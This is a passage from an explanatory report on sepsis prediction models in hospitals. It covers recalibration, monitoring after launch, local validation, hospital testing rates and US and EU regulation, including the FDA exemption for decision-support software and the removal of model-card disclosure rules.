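Before anyone sees the results, the hospital should write down which ones would stop the rollout. After months of mapping and training, a project team will be tempted to find reasons to accept whatever accuracy it gets. The criteria should be based on the planned use. For example, a hospital whose nurses can check 20 patients a day might decide not to go live unless those checks find at least two patients a day with sepsis whom doctors have not begun to test or treat. A minimum AUROC of 0.7 or 0.8 is a poor criterion, and Van Calster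 and colleagues say that such cut-offs "lack scientific underpinning". The hospital could also set a rule for after the alerts go live, such as switching them off for review if their number doubles within two weeks.

### What to do when the model disappoints

If a model ranks patients acceptably but gives the wrong risks, the hospital can recalibrate it. In logistic recalibration, z is the natural logarithm of a patient's odds, ln(risk / (1 − risk)), and the correction is

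new z = a + b × old z

The hospital finds a and b by fitting a logistic regression to its own patients, with the old z as the only input. To adjust only the intercept, it keeps b at 1 and changes a. If it also adjusts the slope, b changes too, which moves the predicted risks further apart or closer together.

Suppose a model gives three different risks to 1,000 patients, and 54 of them develop sepsis.

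| Patients | Model's risk | Developed sepsis | Intercept adjusted (a = −0.62) | Intercept and slope adjusted (a = −1.5, b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 2% | 22 (3.1%) | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| 200 | 10% | 14 (7.0%) | 5.7% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 50% | 18 (18.0%) | 35% | 18% |

The original model predicts 84 cases. Adjusting the intercept brings the total down to 54, but it makes the estimate for the largest group worse, because that group's predicted risk was already too low. Adjusting the slope as well corrects the estimates for all three groups. A slope of 0.5 means the original risks were much too extreme. Van Calster and colleagues cite a real model for COVID-19 deaths whose average slope was 0.50 across 24 groups of patients.

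Neither adjustment changes how the patients are ranked by risk, so the AUROC is 0.68 for all three sets of risks. For an alert, recalibrating therefore achieves nothing more than changing the threshold would. With the second correction above, alerting at a corrected risk of 10% flags the same patients as alerting at an original risk of 20%. The correction matters when staff see the risk itself, or when a guideline sets the risk at which they should act.

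Using one intercept for the wards and another for the emergency department can change the AUROC for the whole hospital, because some ward patients will move above or below some emergency patients in the risk ranking. The AUROC within each department stays the same.

If a model ranks patients poorly, the hospital has to refit it by estimating new weights or building new trees from local patients' data. Refitting can raise or lower the AUROC, so the hospital has to test the refitted model on patients whose data it did not use for refitting. A complete refit takes a lot of data, but Michigan researchers improved their kidney-injury model for most outcomes by adding only ten rounds of trees. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model has fixed coefficients, so hospitals that still use it can only recalibrate it or change the threshold.

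Switching the model off is the sensible choice if it ranks patients poorly and the hospital can't refit it, or if most of its alerts come after doctors have acted. Changing the alert threshold would not solve either problem.

### Why live alerts are hard to monitor

Once staff can see the alerts, the hospital no longer knows what would have happened without them. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would meet the Sepsis-3 definition if nobody saw the alerts. Doctors see the alerts and treat early, which prevents organ failure in five of the 20. Those five now count as false alarms even though the alerts helped them, so the PPV falls from 20% to 15%.

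The alerts also lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for eight other patients, whose kidneys are failing for a different reason. These patients now meet the definition, so the PPV rises to 23%. A manager who compared this with the 20% from the silent trial would conclude that little had changed, although the alerts had altered the recorded outcome of 13 patients in 100.

Wong and colleagues call this kind of change in clinicians' behaviour a widely recognized challenge with no standard solution, citing a 2025 paper by Ansari, Baur and colleagues on monitoring models after launch. The problem gets worse if the hospital retrains the model on these patients. It would learn from the five whom early treatment saved that similar patients are at low risk, and it would become less likely to warn about the next one. Models that predict death have only part of this problem, because an alert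 can prevent a death but can't add one to the data just by prompting a test.

The model's inputs may also change once it is in use. Van Calster and colleagues note that staff may measure them more carefully, which is good for patients but can make the predictions less accurate.

The most reliable remedy is to hide the alerts for a random share of patients, as MetroHealth did in its trial. The model's accuracy among those patients is largely free of both distortions, though staff may still change their habits for all patients. These patients lose any benefit the alerts would have brought, which is easier to justify while nobody knows whether the alerts help.

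An easier method is to track figures that can be calculated without knowing patients' outcomes, such as the number of alerts per day, the average score and the share of missing inputs. These would quickly have revealed the surge in alerts when COVID-19 arrived, or the change of diagnosis codes in 2015. They can't show whether patients with the same readings now have a different risk of sepsis.

Hospitals can also have clinicians review a random sample of charts each month, from both flagged and unflagged patients. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* describes current monitoring as often "manual, sporadic, and reactive", and argues for statistical tests that need few patients with confirmed outcomes. Chart review could provide those outcomes. It helps mainly with the eight patients in the example, because a reviewer can see that their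 kidneys were failing for another reason, but it can't show which patients would have developed sepsis without early treatment.

### One external test or repeated local ones?

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that readers may wrongly take "validated" to mean that a model is approved for clinical use. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever truly validated. One of their examples is the COVID-19 model with a slope of 0.50. Its average AUROC across the 24 groups of patients was 0.77, but in a new place it could plausibly be from 0.63 to 0.87. The number of deaths there could be from 0.23 to 1.89 times the number predicted.

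Perhaps hospitals should repeatedly test each model on their own patients instead of relying on external validation. A local test directly measures how well the model works for those patients, and repeating it detects changes that a single study elsewhere would miss.

Tests done elsewhere are still useful. It took 24 tests in different places to show how widely the COVID-19 model's accuracy varied, and a hospital needs some evidence before it spends months on data mapping and a silent trial. Small hospitals may also have too few cases to rely on their own results. Van Calster and colleagues want more external validation, in many places, followed by a local test before use and monitoring afterwards. They object to treating one good result as final. They even question whether journals should require an external validation in every paper introducing a model, because this may encourage researchers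 to report results from a single favourable setting.

A hospital also has to decide how often to repeat the local test. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), a report for the Paragon Health Institute, proposes retesting AI devices at gradually longer intervals, to find unstable devices early and reduce the work of testing stable ones. This would not require hospitals to see the manufacturer's code or show the manufacturer patient data.

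This schedule suits a model that is unstable from the start better than one that drifts slowly. Van Calster and colleagues describe kidney-injury models, built on 2003 data from veterans' hospitals, that increasingly overestimated risk up to 2012 while their AUROC stayed at around 0.75. As with EuroSCORE, a hospital that checked only the AUROC would have missed this. Long intervals are riskiest when conditions change suddenly, so a hospital should also retest after a merger, a new laboratory system or a change in coding, even if no test is due.

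### Which hospitals test their models

The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's surveys of hospital information technology. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*, describes an analysis of the 2023 data led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota. About 65% of the 2,425 hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias. These shares count only hospitals that tested most or all of their models (*Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity*).

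Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, report higher shares for 2024.

| Hospitals that did this for most or all of their models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested accuracy on their own data | 61% | 66% |
| Tested for bias | 44% | 53% |
| Monitored models after launch | not reported | 53% |
| All three | not reported | 47% |
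| None of the three | not reported | 33% |

These figures probably overstate how much useful testing takes place. Hospitals reported on themselves, and only about half of those invited in 2024 responded. The survey also had no question about how they had tested, so a hospital that once calculated an AUROC on old records could give the same answer about accuracy as one that had run a six-month silent trial.

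Hospitals with less money and expertise test their models less. In the 2024 survey, 41% of independent hospitals with predictive models had tested most or all of them for accuracy, compared with 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system. Nong told McDill that critical access and rural hospitals often buy models "off the shelf", which can be designed for quite different patients. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to report local testing than those that used them for outpatient follow-up.

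*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 69% of hospitals used predictive models in 2025 but does not cover testing, so it is unclear whether the improvement between 2023 and 2024 has continued.

The hospitals least likely to test a model also tend to have the fewest cases to test it on. Small hospitals with similar patients could pool their results to reach 100 cases sooner, but each would then know only how the model performs across the group.

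## Who must check these models, and what must vendors disclose?

Federal rules did not require Epic to publish an independent test of its sepsis model before hospitals began using it, and they still do not require this of vendors. A company that sells its model as a medical device must show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how accurate it is, but a 2016 law exempts much of the software that advises clinicians. A separate rule requires vendors to describe their predictive models to hospitals, but the government will drop it on 28 December 2026.

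### The exemption for software that advises clinicians

The 2016 law is the 21st Century Cures Act. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, it took certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. Software that isn't a device needs no FDA review before sale. Two law firms' guides, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), and an overview from the training provider CITI Program describe the conditions. To be exempt, software must meet all four:

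- It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision and does not make it for them.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

A sepsis model that uses laboratory results and leaves the decision to a doctor arguably meets the second and third conditions. Whether it meets the first is debatable, because a model that rescores a patient every 15 minutes may be tracking a pattern in monitor readings.

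The fourth condition is the hardest to apply. An alert might list a lactate of 2.6, a pulse of 115 and a high white cell count as its main reasons. The doctor can check all three and disagree with the alert, but she can't tell from them how often the model is right. None of the four conditions concerns accuracy, so a model with an AUROC of 0.63 can qualify as easily as one with 0.92.

When Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018, the FDA had published only a draft of how it would interpret the conditions for exemption. Vendors judged for themselves whether their software met them. Hospitals that already ran Epic's record system could add the model to it.

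### How the FDA has interpreted the exemption

The FDA issued strict final guidance in September 2022, at about the time Epic released version 2. The guidance's examples of devices included software that detects a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and alerts a clinician. Part of the reasoning was that a clinician who has to act quickly has little time to review the basis for an alert.

Epic's alerts appear to fit that example, yet hospitals kept adopting version 2. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* points out that FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking and creates no legally enforceable duties. A vendor that interprets the law differently can keep selling its model, but it risks FDA enforcement under the law itself.

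The 2022 guidance was unpopular with industry. McCarty (2026), in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance*, writes that it "set a dismal record for pushback". According to Covington, the critics included the current chairman of the Senate's health committee. They argued that the FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote and so discouraged companies from developing new tools.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced the guidance with a more permissive version. According to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), the agency did so without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

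The FDA will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* adds that the change covers certain prediction software. Such software is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for it.

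Sepsis alerts may benefit little from the new guidance. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* warns that software for time-critical decisions can still fall under FDA oversight, and decisions about treating sepsis are among the most urgent in a hospital. The guidance is probably more helpful for models that predict readmission within 30 days, where a clinician has hours or days to consider the prediction.

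### The disclosure rule and its removal

The other federal check applied to record systems. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies them. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified software. Hospitals need it for Medicare's interoperability programmes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

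ONC's HTI-1 rule added predictive models to ONC's certification programme, defining them broadly as software that learns relationships from training data and uses them to predict, classify, recommend, evaluate or analyse. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that vendors did not have to offer such models, but any vendor that did had to give users enough technical information to judge the models. This requirement began on 1 January 2025, according to ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023).

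The information consists of 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. They cover who built and paid for the model, its intended use, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performs and who will monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that vendors must write the descriptions in plain language and make them available on screen or through a link. The rule also requires vendors to manage the risks of their models.

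A model card lets a hospital compare a vendor's claims with the hospital's own results, but the rule set no minimum accuracy. Epic could have put its own AUROC for version 1 on such a card, and a buyer would still have needed to notice that this figure was based on billing codes.

In December 2025 ONC proposed removing 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revising seven. One of the revisions in the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would "fully remove" the model card requirements. The final rule, HTI-5, removes only 14 criteria, and *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes it as significantly scaled back. But it still removes the model card requirements. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule also ends vendors' duties to manage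 the models' risks and keep the information up to date.

The old requirement is therefore still in force in early December 2026, but only for about three more weeks. HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a letter to Congress from the Government Accountability Office.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. HHS expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion across all the criteria it removes or revises, not just model cards. The EHR Association (2026), the record vendors' trade group, welcomed several of the changes but did not mention model cards.

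Most people who commented on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some pointed out that the main readers are the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, which is a good answer to ONC's first reason. A committee deciding whether to switch on a model can use a description of its training data, even though a nurse responding to an alert cannot.

ONC's argument about other regulators is even weaker. The FDA had eased its enforcement nine months earlier, and many of the models built into record systems fall outside FDA review. Nonalgorithmic concludes that only the nondiscrimination rule still applies to those models. That rule concerns unequal treatment, so a model that is equally inaccurate for everyone would not violate it.

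### The FDA's class for sepsis software

Some vendors submit their sepsis software to the FDA for review. The agency classifies it under 21 CFR 880.6316 as a "software device to aid in the prediction or diagnosis of sepsis" and places it in class II, the middle of three risk levels.

The FDA authorized the first product in the class, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024 through the De Novo process, which is for new kinds of devices with nothing comparable on the market. Later products can use a shorter route, 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one.

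ImmunoScore has a narrower use than Epic's model. It makes one prediction per patient, from up to 22 inputs, after a doctor has suspected sepsis and ordered a blood culture. It can't warn a doctor who hasn't yet thought of sepsis, and its makers did not have to show that it could.

On 30 April 2026 the FDA cleared a second kind of product, the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device. Bayesian Health also markets TREWS, the Johns Hopkins system whose effect on deaths is disputed. The new device monitors all adult patients from their arrival, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, and displays a flag when it calculates a high risk. Its 115 inputs include orders for medications and consultations, so a doctor's suspicion of sepsis can influence its flags, as happened with version 1 of Epic's model.

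### What Bayesian Health had to show

Bayesian Health's summary of its evidence, which the FDA (2026) published with the clearance letter, describes a test on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. A program first ruled out the encounters with no sign of infection and sepsis-related organ dysfunction. Doctors reviewed the rest and decided who had sepsis and when it began. They also checked a sample of those the program had ruled out.

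One advantage of this outcome label over Sepsis-3 or billing codes is that a patient with untreated sepsis could still count as a case if the signs were in the record.

The company counted each encounter once. A flag for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if it appeared within 24 hours of onset. The missing values in this table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
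|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly timed flag, or any flag if no sepsis | 185 | 784 | 969 |
| No such flag | 48 | 6,715 | 6,763 |
| Total | 233 | 7,499 | 7,732 |

Sensitivity was 79.4% (confidence interval 74.2% to 84.6%) and specificity was 89.5% (88.8% to 90.2%). The summary reports these as "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", terms used when results are compared with doctors' judgement rather than with a definitive test. Of the 969 encounters in the first row, 19% involved sepsis.

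A patient can receive several flags, so the company also judged each flag separately. Of 1,895 flags, 221 were correct (a PPV of 11.7%), so staff would see seven or eight false flags for each correct one.

The device missed one of the two targets the company set before the test. The lower end of the confidence interval was supposed to be above 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. The device easily met the specificity target, but it caught only 185 of the 233 cases and needed about 198 to meet the sensitivity target. The FDA cleared it anyway, based on "the totality of device performance", according to the summary.

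The test also gives little evidence about whether the model warns early. The 24-hour window extends to both sides of onset, so a flag ten hours after sepsis began could count as correct. The summary gives no separate result for flags that came before onset, or before a doctor ordered a test or treatment. Restricting the evaluation in these ways removed most of the apparent accuracy of version 1 of Epic's model.

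The comparison with ImmunoScore doesn't fill this gap. Bayesian Health argued that the two products share an intended use, and that any judgment of the PPV should account for the lower sepsis rate among its patients (about 3%). The point about PPV is fair. But finding sepsis that nobody suspects is harder than sorting patients whom doctors already suspect of having it, and equivalence to ImmunoScore can't show that the new device finds unsuspected cases well.

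The summary lists several groups for whom nobody has validated the device:

- children;
- patients in labour or maternity units;
- patients who have had surgery in the past 90 minutes;
- trauma patients whose condition is not yet stable.

The device isn't approved for children, but the other groups include adults, for whom it is approved throughout their stay in acute care. A hospital that switches it on everywhere would rely on untested predictions for some patients. ImmunoScore has gaps too, including intensive care.

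Bayesian Health found no statistically significant differences in performance by race, gender, age or ethnicity. But with only 233 sepsis cases in total, the smaller groups would have had too few to reveal a difference. The summary also doesn't give separate results for the four hospitals, so a buyer can't see how much accuracy varied between them.

Besides accuracy, the review covered the company's tests of what happens when inputs are missing or measurements vary, whether users understand the flags, and how well the software resists cyberattacks. The company also has a plan to monitor performance after sale, investigate any decline and tell users about it. HTI-5 removes the comparable duty for predictive models in certified record systems.

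### The European Union

The EU has no equivalent of the Cures Act exemption. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally a device of at least class IIa. An independent organization, called a notified body, must assess it before sale.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI in medical devices that need a third-party assessment as high-risk. The vendor must manage risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight. It must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and monitor the system after sale. Hospitals' duties include following those instructions and monitoring how the system performs. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure, and it does not require vendors to publish an independent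 test.

Under the 2024 text, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until August 2028 at the latest.

### Who should do the checking?

Habib and colleagues are among the researchers who want models externally validated before hospitals adopt them widely. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model supports their case, because hundreds of hospitals had it before the Michigan team showed how poorly it ranked patients there. A vendor could have paid for tests at ten new hospitals and published all the results, which would have cost far less than having every customer discover the problem separately.

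It is less clear that FDA review would have caught the problem. When Kamran and colleagues counted every score until discharge, version 1 had a sensitivity of 79%, and their figures imply a specificity of about 79%. Both are just below the 80% that Bayesian Health aimed for. The comparison is rough, because Kamran and colleagues studied only hospitalized patients and their count was more generous than a 24-hour window. But if regulators counted late alerts as successes, they could have passed a model that gave almost no warning before doctors acted.

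Vendors reply that hospitals can inspect a model and adjust it to their own patients. Epic has made this argument since 2021. It is stronger for version 2, which hospitals can retrain, than for version 1. It also fits the evidence that accuracy varies between hospitals, which means no test before sale can replace a local one.

But this argument holds only if hospitals have the staff to do the work, and in the 2024 survey a third of those with predictive models did not test or monitor most of them. In June 2026, HHS leaders said that health care organizations wanted the department's help in evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*), but HHS removed the model cards four months later.

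Critics of device regulation worry about delay, and the Bayesian Health case partly supports them. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record shows that the agency received the application on 6 March 2025 and took almost 14 months to clear it. A similar wait for version 2 of Epic's model would have kept hospitals on the less accurate version 1 for another year, although version 1 would also have had to pass a review.

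Updates are also difficult to regulate. The FDA can approve a plan for future changes in advance, so that a company doesn't need a new application for each one, but its record for the Bayesian Health device shows no such plan. A system that clears one fixed product is poorly suited to a model that every hospital retrains on its own patients. If each retrained copy needed its own application, few hospitals would retrain the model, and the rest would keep using one fitted to other hospitals' patients.

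For models outside the device rules, hospitals can demand information through their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends that purchase agreements require vendors to disclose the 31 attributes, and to do so again with every update. For a sepsis model, a hospital could also ask which outcome label the vendor used, whether the vendor counted scores from after the first order for tests or treatment, and how the results differed between hospitals. A large health system can probably insist on answers, but a small rural hospital that already depends on the vendor's record system has much less bargaining power.
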